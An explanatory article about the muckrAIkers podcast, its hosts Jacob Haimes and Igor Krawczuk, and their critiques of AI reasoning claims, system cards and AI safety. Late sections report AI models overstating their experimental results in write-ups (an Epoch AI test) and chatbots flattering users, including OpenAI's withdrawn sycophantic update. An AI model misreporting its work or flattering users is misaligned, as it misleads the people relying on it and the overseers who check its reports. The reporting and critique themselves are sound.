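# muckrAIkers: Jacob Haimes and Igor Krawczuk's podcast on AI industry claims

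## What is muckrAIkers, who makes it and how does an episode work?

muckrAIkers is a podcast about the artificial intelligence industry. Its hosts, Jacob Haimes and Igor Krawczuk, take a product launch, a research paper, a company's safety claim or a piece of policy news and work out how much of it deserves belief. "Muck" is their word for the hype in an announcement, and "meaning" is the information left once the hype is gone. The title slips the letters AI into "muckrakers", the old name for American journalists who exposed corporate and political wrongdoing in the early twentieth century. Kairos.fm, a podcast producer that Haimes founded, publishes the show. By 1 December 2026 muckrAIkers had 29 episodes on its own site.

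The podcast began in September 2024. The earliest episode with a known date is "OpenAI's o1, aka. Strawberry", which Goodpods' *Top 10 muckrAIkers Episodes* dates to 23 September. It was either the first or the second episode. Kairos.fm numbers the episodes, and counting back from number 11, a January 2025 interview, leaves two episodes before the discussion of open-source AI on 16 October 2024. One is the o1 episode, and the other came out shortly before or after it.

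The show is mostly about language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on them. Companies compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score each model, and the hosts spend a good deal of time discussing what those scores measure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on the goals and values its designers or users intend. The hosts are wary even of the term "AI". Haimes's introduction refers to "so-called AI", and he puts the term in quotation marks on his personal site.

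### The hosts

Haimes works in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, which the show often criticises as a field. After earning a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a master's in computational modelling at the University of Colorado Boulder, he helped run information systems for a healthcare organisation. By February 2025, according to *Jacob Haimes Resume* (2025), he was managing research projects at Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships. He also led discussion groups for BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory AI safety courses.

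Haimes founded Kairos.fm in October 2023 to bring good technical material to a wider public. Its first show, *Into AI Safety*, started that November with advice for newcomers on how to read a paper and apply for a research programme. On 3 June 2024, the show released Haimes's interview with "the almost Dr. Igor Krawczuk", which ran for two hours and 59 minutes and came with 115 links. The muckrAIkers episode on o1 followed sixteen weeks later. Haimes's résumé quotes Krawczuk, by then his co-host, calling *Into AI Safety* "one of the better AI safety intro media".

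Krawczuk was a doctoral student at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, from 2019 to 2024, researching the mathematics of machine learning. EPFL lists a 2023 paper under his name on optimisation spread across several machines and another on adversarial training, which makes a model more resistant to inputs designed to fool it. He is now lead machine learning and automation engineer at Adaptyv Biosystems, a Swiss biotechnology company. Some of what he reports on the show comes from his own work with machine learning systems.

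### From the opening line to the muck

The episodes of December 2025, January 2026 and May 2026 open with nearly the same words. Haimes promises to highlight recent events, put the important ones in context and "try to separate muck from meaning". Krawczuk thanks him and names the week's subject, usually as a joke. In *Tech Bros Love AI Waifus*, which discusses OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, Krawczuk announced that they would be talking about porn.

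The rest of the format is easiest to follow in an early episode, *OpenAI's o1, aka. Strawberry*. It covers o1, a model that OpenAI presented in September 2024 as able to reason, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to its chapter list, the episode begins with about three minutes of other news and a short segment called "Hot off the press". The hosts then discuss why anyone might care about o1, what it is, how OpenAI is selling it, and how OpenAI explains it technically. The technical part is the longest, at sixteen of the fifty minutes. After a thirteen-minute detour into a dispute over another model, Reflection, the hosts ask why any of it matters and finish with "Scraping away the muck". Because the sales pitch comes before the technical explanation, listeners can compare the explanation with the claim.

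The same page includes a correction. Around the 32nd minute, Krawczuk named the wrong version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, while telling a story. Haimes recorded the right version over his co-host's voice and said so in the episode description. Few listeners would have noticed the edit, so disclosing it suggests that the hosts are open about their errors, at least small ones.

When an announcement comes with a long document, Haimes and Krawczuk read it closely. In a December 2024 episode, they spent more than seventy minutes on o1's system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. They went from an early figure to the bias measurements in the appendix, and put the figures they discussed on the show's website. Two of the episode's chapters are titled "Rant". In the episode description, they call such cards "press-releases-in-disguise"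 and argue that reading them adversarially is the only way to get anything out of them.

Each episode's notes also link to its sources, so listeners can check the hosts' claims. The notes for the June 2025 episode on Donald Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" have 27 links. Those on the danger of merging government databases include the libertarian Cato Institute and the conservative American Enterprise Institute, both well to the right of the hosts, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union. Since February 2026 the notes have been shorter, with a selection of sources under the heading "Critical Links" and the rest on the Kairos.fm site.

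### How the format changed

The show released its first eight episodes between mid-October and the end of December 2024. Most were at least an hour long and responded to a recent event, such as a funding round, a new Claude model or a White House memorandum. The pace then slowed to nine episodes in 2025 and ten in the first eleven months of 2026. Episodes also got shorter, though unevenly. In 2025, an episode on the Chinese lab DeepSeek ran for 15 minutes in February, another on the lab ran for 91 minutes in April, and an August episode ran for 84. The five episodes from January to May 2026 all lasted between 39 and 58 minutes.

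The longest episode by far is the interview with Chris Canal, the show's first guest, which was released on 27 January 2025 and runs for 199 minutes. Canal co-founded EquiStamp, a company that evaluates language models and has done contract work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He and the hosts discussed whether intelligence is one thing or several separate competencies, how definitions of AGI keep changing, and test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while answering. They spent about nineteen minutes on the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The episode description ended with a recruitment notice for EquiStamp, which is odd but harmless on a show about reading promotional material sceptically. No later episode title names a guest.

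"Hot off the press" disappears from the chapter lists after that interview, but the news segment continued without the label. *The Mythical AI Bear* (March 2026) opens with almost three minutes on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reaction to a Super Bowl advertisement. The endings changed more. In 2024 the last chapter was usually called "The muck" or something similar, and in it the hosts separated the hype in an announcement from the substance. By 2026 the closing chapters had titles such as "Finding Local Opportunities for Action" and "So What Do We Actually Do With This?", and the hosts had shifted somewhat from assessing launches towards advising listeners on what to do about the industry.

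### What the hosts say they are trying to do

Krawczuk described the podcast's aim when he and Haimes recorded *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic* on 14 December 2025. He said they try to give a "technically grounded" and realistic assessment of a situation. Then, because they find the situation "objectively horrible", he said, they criticise it and point to what would make it less so. He added that for the criticism to be credible, "you can't strawman", meaning attack a weak version of the other side's case.

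Krawczuk took his examples of straw men from fellow AI critics. Some object that generative models cannot do graphic design the way people can, which he thinks is true but misses why people adopt the tools anyway. Others find a puzzle that a model cannot solve and wrongly conclude that the model is useless. He was speaking as the "stronger AI hater" of the pair, in an episode about how he had partly changed his mind on AI coding tools. Haimes replied that he had never thought the technology useless, but worried that people who build with it stop understanding what they have built.

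Haimes described the show's purpose more mildly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in AI safety post. He wrote that talk about AI suffers from "imprecise sensationalism", so readers need a critical eye for press releases, news coverage and academic papers. He also wrote that the show helps people understand the motives and likely next steps of the major players. He was therefore claiming some skill at prediction, which later events can test, unlike a general attitude of suspicion.

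### The AI Booster Tier List

The hosts' fullest statement about the people they disagree with is an episode recorded on 7 April 2026 and released on 4 May. An AI booster, in their usage, is someone who promotes AI beyond what they think the evidence supports. A tier list is a ranking format in which S stands above A. Krawczuk and Haimes rank boosters from A, the least committed, down to F, and suggest how to talk to each. (S is for the hosts, or by Haimes's reckoning for Haimes alone.)

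| Tier | Who belongs there | How to talk to them |
|---|---|---|
| A: genuine enthusiast | People who use AI in good faith and will concede its harms | Raise harms you can back up, and be honest |
| B: denial-prone booster | People who deny or deflect the same harms | Find out what drives the denial, such as fear for a job |
| C: financially adjacent booster | People who gain indirectly while AI stays in fashion: shareholders, consultants, some AI safety researchers | Look for a way out of the financial tie |
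| D: corporate booster | People with the power to impose AI on others, such as executives who use it to justify layoffs | Make a business case |
| E: product and platform booster | People whose AI products fail if public feeling turns | Warn them that customers may come to hate the product |
| F: model builder | People whose standing depends on AI, such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei | One conversation is unlikely to work |

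People in the first two tiers may use AI in exactly the same way but differ in how they answer an objection about, say, plagiarism or badly paid data workers. Krawczuk compared them to two people who eat cheese, one who admits the harm and struggles to give it up and another who insists there is no harm. In the lower tiers, the hosts care more about power and ownership, and Krawczuk borrowed Marx's distinction between people who live by working and people who live off what they own. Part of his advice for tier D drew on a German scheme in which people pay a small fee on every USB stick, printer and copier, and copyright associations share the money among their members. He thought someone could raise venture capital to do the same for the works that AI companies use.

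The classification is loose. The tiers measure candour at the top, income in the middle and dependence on public mood at the bottom, so one person can fit several. The hosts put Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in all of the last three, then decided that Nvidia fits better in D and E. When Haimes asked why they had a list at all if everyone overlapped, Krawczuk called it a "framing device". The hosts also said, without offering figures, that the loud, all-in booster is rare and that most enthusiasts deserve a presumption of good faith. This is still useful advice for their audience, since Krawczuk complained that AI critics tend to treat everyone on the other side as a single mass.

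A bonus category, "crit-hype", covers criticism that also promotes what it criticises. For example, a campaigner who warns that a company's system is too powerful to release also tells the public how powerful it is. When the hosts reached tier C, Krawczuk admitted that it arguably covered the two of them, since a podcast about AI needs AI to stay interesting. He said in their defence that both had engineering trades to go back to, and that they were "completely failing at the grift".

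### Audience

The public figures are consistent with what he said. In early 2026, when the 9 February episode was the newest, *muckrAIkers* had three ratings on Apple Podcasts, all five stars. In March 2026, the app Castbox showed one subscriber and 46 plays, and the podcast directory Rephonic listed the show 56th among technology podcasts on Apple's Irish chart and 199th on the Swiss one. Haimes's Effective Altruism Forum post about the Canal interview received five points and no comments.

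These figures don't measure the show's total audience. Castbox counts only its own users, and most people never rate a podcast they like. In a country as small as Ireland, a podcast may need only a handful of new followers to reach the technology chart. The figures also don't show who the listeners are, which could matter more than how many there are for a show about a specialised industry.

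## How do the hosts judge what AI models can do, and how has that held up?

Haimes and Krawczuk's first long discussion of whether AI would keep improving was "The End of Scaling?", released on 19 November 2024. Scaling means improving a language model by making it bigger and training it on more text with more computing power. It had worked for years, but that month The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the leading companies were getting less from it than before. The hosts compared those reports with economic forecasts and technical papers, and spent about eight minutes on quantization.

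Quantization stores the numbers inside a model with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. A paper published that month had found that the more text a model learned from, the more this compression damaged it. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University called it "the most important paper in a long time", according to The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision*, and thought the field had reached the limits of quantization. The models in the study were much smaller than commercial ones, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

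The reports of a slowdown may well have been right. In December 2025, the hosts discussed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o in May 2024. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Krawczuk took the claim to mean that OpenAI's later gains came from further training after pretraining. But the models kept improving, so a slowdown in one method was a poor guide to the pace of the whole field.

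### "Reasoning" or rambling?

Many of the later gains came from so-called reasoning models such as o1. In muckrAIkers' *AI, Reasoning or Rambling?* (July 2025), the hosts rename them "Large Rambling Models". They argue that reasoning in the classical sense requires logic and consistency, and that the big technology companies have replaced that definition with a generic statement about information processing. They also argue that the models' written working, called a trace, is often irrelevant and only appears to improve benchmark scores. They attribute the gains largely to benchmark gaming and best-of-N sampling, which means generating many answers to a problem and keeping the best one.

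Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time. If it is sampled 50 times independently, it has about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer right, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Sampling more answers doesn't make the model better at the problem, and someone or something still has to pick out the right one. Tests can do that for a computer program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof, but a lawyer would have to read all 50 versions of a legal memo.

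The episode notes link to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how repeated tries affected a model's success at fixing real software bugs. A DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try each and 56% with 250 tries each, using automatic tests to select the fixes. On problems without an automatic check, methods for choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving results after a few hundred tries.

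But a reasoning model normally gives its user one answer, so sampling alone can't explain why it does better. Another paper in the notes, from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, helps explain the improvement. It compared models before and after reasoning training. The trained versions did better on a single try, but with enough tries the untrained versions solved more problems. The training seemed mostly to make models more likely to give answers that they could already find occasionally. This fits the hosts' account of the models of early 2025, although a user who gets the right answer first time still benefits a good deal.

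### Two papers against the reasoning models

Apple researchers took a different approach in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), testing how models performed as problems got harder. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could control, rather than the usual maths and coding benchmarks, because models may have seen the benchmark answers in training and the complexity of those problems is hard to measure (Goedecke, 2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

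According to Dubach's summary in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, ordinary models did better on the easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both collapsed on the hard ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. Oddly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve a five-disc tower puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

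Critics replied quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, objected that Apple made the models list every move, even if they lacked the space, and then treated failure as an inability to reason. A ten-disc tower takes 1,023 moves, and a person who understood the method might also give up. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study was a more thorough version of the trick questions people already used to embarrass language models. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, that even the newest models could not reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training. He also cited the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's finding that a trace can look correct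 and still end in a wrong answer.

The criticisms seriously weaken the results on the largest puzzles. They don't explain why the model failed on a puzzle that takes 11 moves, since that puzzle was solvable and its solution was short enough to write out. Apple's researchers suspected that the model had been trained on fewer examples of that puzzle, which is close to what the hosts believed.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested for a different weakness by asking models to define a concept, such as a rhyme scheme or a psychological bias, and then use it. The models gave a correct definition about 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example of it. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme and then completed a verse with a word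 that did not rhyme.

Students do this too. The researchers answered that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways, so someone who gets the key questions right has usually grasped the idea. Nobody has shown that this is true of language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a similar worry about testing. In an August 2026 episode of another podcast, *The Joy of Why*, Strogatz and Levin discussed her proposal to test AI with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

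So the hosts had good reason to distrust both the word "reasoning" and the benchmark scores, but their conclusion that the systems were "surprisingly useful autocorrects" has held up poorly. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Benchmark gaming can't explain that result, because the problem had no known solution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still described the science of how such models work as "far from settled".

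### Krawczuk changes his mind

Krawczuk had another reason for doubting the models, which he explained in December 2025 when he abandoned it. He had thought models would remain unable to do tasks with more than a certain number of steps, even fairly simple ones, because each step gave the model more to keep track of and another chance to go wrong. He said people notice when they have stopped making sense and use notation and tools to keep their reasoning sound, but he saw nothing inside a language model that did the same.

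The simplest version of this argument multiplies probabilities. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The same improvement raises the longest task that a system completes half the time from about 69 steps to about 693. The argument was a fair reason for pessimism when models were unreliable, but it also means that a small improvement per step can suddenly make a useless tool useful. A system that can run its own code, read the error message and try again also succeeds more often than this calculation implies.

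Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, changed Krawczuk's mind after the release of the Opus 4.5 model. Someone at his company gave it a data file from a laboratory instrument and asked, more or less, what it could make of it. The columns had no headings, and the file name was the only clue to what they contained. On the first try, Claude Code built a sensible viewer for that kind of data. Krawczuk later found that people had discussed such data online and built similar tools, so he credited the model with impressive recall rather than reasoning.

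One file at one company is weak evidence, and Haimes and Krawczuk didn't say how often Claude Code failed. Krawczuk's broader report is more persuasive. He had compared AI coding to a casino, where people remember their wins and never add up their losses. He said he could now get nearly consistent results on a particular task without supervising every run or spending a lot of money.

He explained the change with the idea of a rote task, which varies in detail but requires no fresh judgment once a person has begun it. His example was a content-management system, the software behind a blog or news site. Once a programmer has a list of the things it must handle, such as pages, comments, users and images, there is a standard way to build an application that creates, displays, updates and deletes them. Drawing up that list with the customer is not rote, because the customer may want something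 slightly unusual, but a company could make it rote by accepting only customers who fit its existing categories. To predict what AI will do next, Krawczuk suggested asking which tasks people could strip of decisions in this way.

Haimes was less impressed, arguing that Claude Code seemed to need little preparation only because Anthropic had already done it, by building tools and adjusting the training data for coding. Its success was therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work, where someone would have to start almost from scratch. He also pointed out that anyone who cares about the result still has to check it, which may use up the time saved. Krawczuk largely agreed, and expected programmers to become something like senior engineers in charge of interns, writing specifications and checking the results.

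Both hosts still dismissed AGI. Krawczuk's reason was that code is unusually easy to check. A model can write a test, a person can approve it, and the model can then write code until the test passes, producing material for the next round of training. A laboratory experiment, by contrast, may fail for reasons nobody can isolate. He allowed that robotics companies might make progress by breaking physical work into simple parts, but thought each field would need its own effort and that this might not work in some fields. His change of mind did make him slightly more hopeful about the AI companies' finances.

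### The mythical AI bear

Krawczuk expected people to use the improvement in coding to dismiss every other criticism of AI. Three months later, the hosts discussed that habit in *The Mythical AI Bear* (March 2026). The bear is the imaginary critic AI enthusiasts like to argue with, and the hosts complain that real concerns about code quality, jobs, intellectual property and craft get "flattened into caricature". The episode's chapter titles echo the headings of "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", a widely read post by the programmer Thomas Ptacek that the episode notes link to.

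One objection is that programmers who use AI have no idea what is in their code. Ptacek replied that professionals have always been responsible for reading what they add to a project. That is a good answer to someone who thinks nobody reads the code, but a weaker one to Haimes, who had said in December that programmers have to work backwards through code they did not write, which takes longer and makes it easier to miss an unusual case. The notes also link to Cory Doctorow on "reverse centaurs", his term for workers who end up as assistants to a machine. A programmer who spends the day checking AI output could become one, even if the output is good.

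The two sides partly agree on AGI. Ptacek thought that whether the tools work doesn't depend on what AI executives promise, and Krawczuk had said much the same about Claude Code.

### Has the usefulness stayed narrow?

The hosts were too cautious about coding. Shortly before Krawczuk changed his mind, Haimes listed AI writing 90% of code among the promises that were not coming true. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted in March 2025 that this would happen within three to six months, and Haimes was right that it did not happen on that schedule. By December 2026, though, AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs.

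The harder test is work outside coding. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. This is strong evidence against the view that usefulness would stay narrow. The labs may have put in the separate effort for each field that Krawczuk thought necessary, but if so, it took them about a year. His best example, laboratory work, remains outside the test, since the index covers only work that people can deliver online. Claude Fable 5.2 also still fell short on about six projects in ten, and a client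 would have to check the work to find out which ones.

Mathematics is a worse problem for the idea of rote tasks. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that a flow can blow up when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the properties at issue matter little in practice.

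The proof is correct, but there is a dispute about credit. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on a related approach with the help of Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, can blow up, and checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. After OpenAI's announcement, people asked whether its system had drawn on their work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raised questions about their data, and Cook quoted a post interpreting Buckmaster as alleging that their private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have been used.

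If the allegation were true, OpenAI's system would deserve less credit for finding the route. It would still have finished a proof that no mathematician had, and that work was not rote in Krawczuk's sense, since nobody could have done it without thinking. Krawczuk had said that a task only needed to be rote, not verifiable, for AI to take it over. His remarks on why coding improved are a better guide here, because a formal proof, like code, gives a machine something definite to check. In mathematics, it seems to have been enough that the task was verifiable, even though it was not rote.

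A test of AI models on AI research also supports the hosts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. The overstatement supports Haimes's point about checking, because a manager who relied on the write-ups would have been misled even though the experiments produced clear numbers.

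In "Bored in the AGI Era", Haimes explains why he has "checked out" of following each new model release, while Krawczuk thinks it worth tracking where the story differs from the evidence. Krawczuk's approach is better for a show that made predictions about what models could do. "Pulling the Ladder Up on Math", their newest episode as of 1 December 2026, starts from the Navier–Stokes result, and Krawczuk tries to explain why mathematicians are upset when much of the internet has answered "so what?" The title suggests a concern about access. OpenAI solved the problem with a system that outsiders could not use, and a mathematician without such a system may struggle to compete, regardless of how the argument over credit ends.

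## Why do the hosts say that AI safety makes users less safe?

Haimes and Krawczuk began their case against AI safety in "OpenAI's o1 System Card, Literally Migraine Inducing" (December 2024), where they argued that companies had turned the "model card" into a "marketing gimmick". Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed model cards in 2019 as a transparency measure. A model card is a short document in which developers state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

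The hosts spent six minutes on the card's first figure, about ten on "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), and about another ten on the outside evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They put "hallucinations" in quotation marks, along with "red-teaming", which means trying to make a model misbehave. One chapter is called "Pass@???", after a score that counts a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds, but means little to a reader who doesn't know how many tries the model had.

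Hallucination rates need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published four months later, reports that o1 made up answers to 16% of a set of questions about people, compared with 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. But o3 also got more of the questions right than o1, 59% against 47%, because it was more willing to answer. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Still, a company writing pure advertising would be unlikely to report that its new models make things up more often than the old one.

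The o1 card had a more basic weakness. OpenAI (2024) left out tests by the American and British government safety institutes, although the hosts linked to them. OpenAI also disclosed that the outside red-teamers, and its own staff testing for catastrophic risks, had worked with a near-final version of o1, not the released one. thezvi, who worries about catastrophic risk far more than the hosts do, complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card was largely not testing o1. He had written a full draft of his review before he learned this.

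Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?* was kinder about the card for the preview version of o1, crediting OpenAI with "a surprising degree of transparency". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines cards from several companies, proposes that an outsider should be able to follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is a more useful test than whether a company is sincere. OpenAI's card was informative, but readers can't follow that path far using measurements of a different version of the model.

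### Safety engineering and alignment

By August 2025 the hosts had turned from one document to the whole field of AI safety. Haimes later summarized their episode *The Co-opting of Safety* as arguing that the prominent kinds of AI safety are branding for better products and for finer control by the people who own them. The episode starts with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. It then contrasts alignment with "real safety engineering".

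Safety engineers work out how a particular use of a system could hurt people and set limits and backups accordingly, while alignment researchers ask whether an AI's goals match those of its designers. The episode notes link to a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits in which the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objects to treating the two as the same thing. A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still injure somebody. In *The AI Safety Circus*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Kill, Khlaaf argued that the AI industry was shrinking an established field and selling "safety benchmarks" that prove almost nothing.

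The hosts discussed underspecification for 34 minutes. It occurs when many different models pass the same test equally well but behave differently in use. In the paper they link to, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting numbers. The models scored almost the same on ordinary tests. But when the researchers gave medical models eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, accuracy varied much more from one model to the next, and the ordinary test scores did not predict which models would fail. The problem is harder for a chatbot that is supposed to help with everything, because nobody can list the conditions it will be used in.

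The "alignment tax" is the performance a model supposedly loses when its developers make it safer. The hosts call it a myth, and a 2022 Anthropic paper in their notes partly supports them. Anthropic's researchers found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, made small models worse at standard tests but made large ones slightly better. For large models, then, the "safety" training also improved the product, much as the hosts suspected. Other safeguards do inconvenience users, and Krawczuk has complained about a filter that could shut down harmless conversations about proteins.

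*Safetywashing* (2024), a paper led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety, had already measured part of what the hosts were describing. It gave several dozen models a general capability score, based on ordinary benchmarks, and checked how closely their safety scores tracked it. Many safety scores tracked it closely, including those for truthfulness and ethical knowledge, so a company could build a more capable model and present the gain as progress on safety. Other safety measures did not correlate with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored worse on safety. The models in the study are long out of date, so it is a poor guide to current benchmarks. The study is also awkward for the hosts because the people who exposed the problem work in AI safety.

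### From alignment to a chatbot people trust

Haimes and Krawczuk made a more serious accusation in *AI Safety for Who?* in October 2025. Krawczuk argued that the central idea of AI safety harms users, so doing it better would not help. He said that researchers who think of a language model as an intelligence with values have to check whether it shares theirs. They can only do this by seeing whether it behaves as they would in situations they can imagine being in, so they train it to produce text that sounds like a person with aims.

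Instruction tuning, which turns a text-continuing model into one that answers requests, makes the model speak as an "I". Haimes pointed out that RLHF then pushes it towards answers that people like. Users chat with the model in the same kind of window they use to message their friends, and they trust it more than they should.

The hosts cited ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, as evidence that it takes very little for people to treat a machine like a person. ELIZA mostly turned people's own words into questions, yet they confided in it. Krawczuk had once lived with people who held a funeral for a car called Fred. He suggested that companies replace the chat window with something like a roulette wheel, or show the tree of words the model might have chosen, so that people remember they are using a machine. Haimes thought this would help a lot but not solve the problem,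 since the text could still include a claim that a person wrote it.

Some users have come to believe during long conversations with chatbots that they are chosen for a special purpose, and a few have hurt themselves or others. Krawczuk said that AI safety was causing such episodes. Haimes, whose parent is a mental health provider, objected because the episodes have several causes, including genes and upbringing. He preferred to call the chatbot a catalyst or a "triggering risk factor". Krawczuk accepted the correction but maintained that a particular person would probably not have had that episode at that time without the chatbot.

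ELIZA supports the hosts' psychological claim better than their historical one. It had no alignment training, so it also shows that people can build a machine that others trust too much without AI safety work. Replika, an AI companion app that the hosts mentioned themselves, opened in 2017, years before ChatGPT.

The hosts' claim about where the methods came from is better supported. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and OpenAI's alignment researchers used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the tuned model was more than 100 times smaller. But that improvement also explains why the whole industry took up the method, and a company with no interest in alignment would have had the same reason to use it. Krawczuk granted that people do instruction tuning because it is "very useful",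 and Haimes added that asking for an answer is easier than working out how to begin one.

Krawczuk was wrong to say that an untuned model left to run "will never, ever refer to itself" as a person. An untuned model continues whatever text it is working from, and if that text is a conversation, it will play a person. In 2020, before OpenAI had instruction-tuned GPT-3, Joshua Barbeau used the website Project December to give the model a description of his dead fiancée. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), the model answered as her, and he talked to it through the night. Tuning can also make a model less person-like, as when OpenAI trained early versions of ChatGPT to tell users that they were talking to a language model without feelings. Krawczuk was right, however, that an untuned model has no settled character, and that anyone who has to coax an answer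 out of it is constantly reminded that it is an autocomplete.

He also exaggerated how much alignment researchers depend on comparison with people. They can test whether a model stays within its permissions, for instance, without asking what a person would do. Researchers have not settled how human-like a safe AI needs to be. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a talk on human-likeness in alignment in December 2025.

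Safety researchers also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user and agree with them, before it became news. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found it in five leading chatbots. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Two years later, Haimes raised this problem as an objection to RLHF while criticising the researchers who had published the evidence for it.

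### How strong is the evidence of harm?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials liked it. As Haimes would have expected, training on what people like caused the problem. But OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so more ordinary safety work would have helped users in this case.

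Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

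The evidence on person-like design is less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, either in text or with one of two voices. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, although people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. A voice should make a chatbot seem more like a person, but voice users at first appeared less lonely and less dependent than text users. That advantage faded with heavy use. If sounding like a person were the main source of harm, voice users should have done worse from the start.

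None of these studies is about psychosis. Haimes and Krawczuk's evidence on that came mainly from press reports, including some in The New York Times and Rolling Stone, about people whose delusions grew while they talked to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It then reported 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Any group of 800 million includes many people who are ill, so the figures don't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, but they do suggest that even a small effect would matter.

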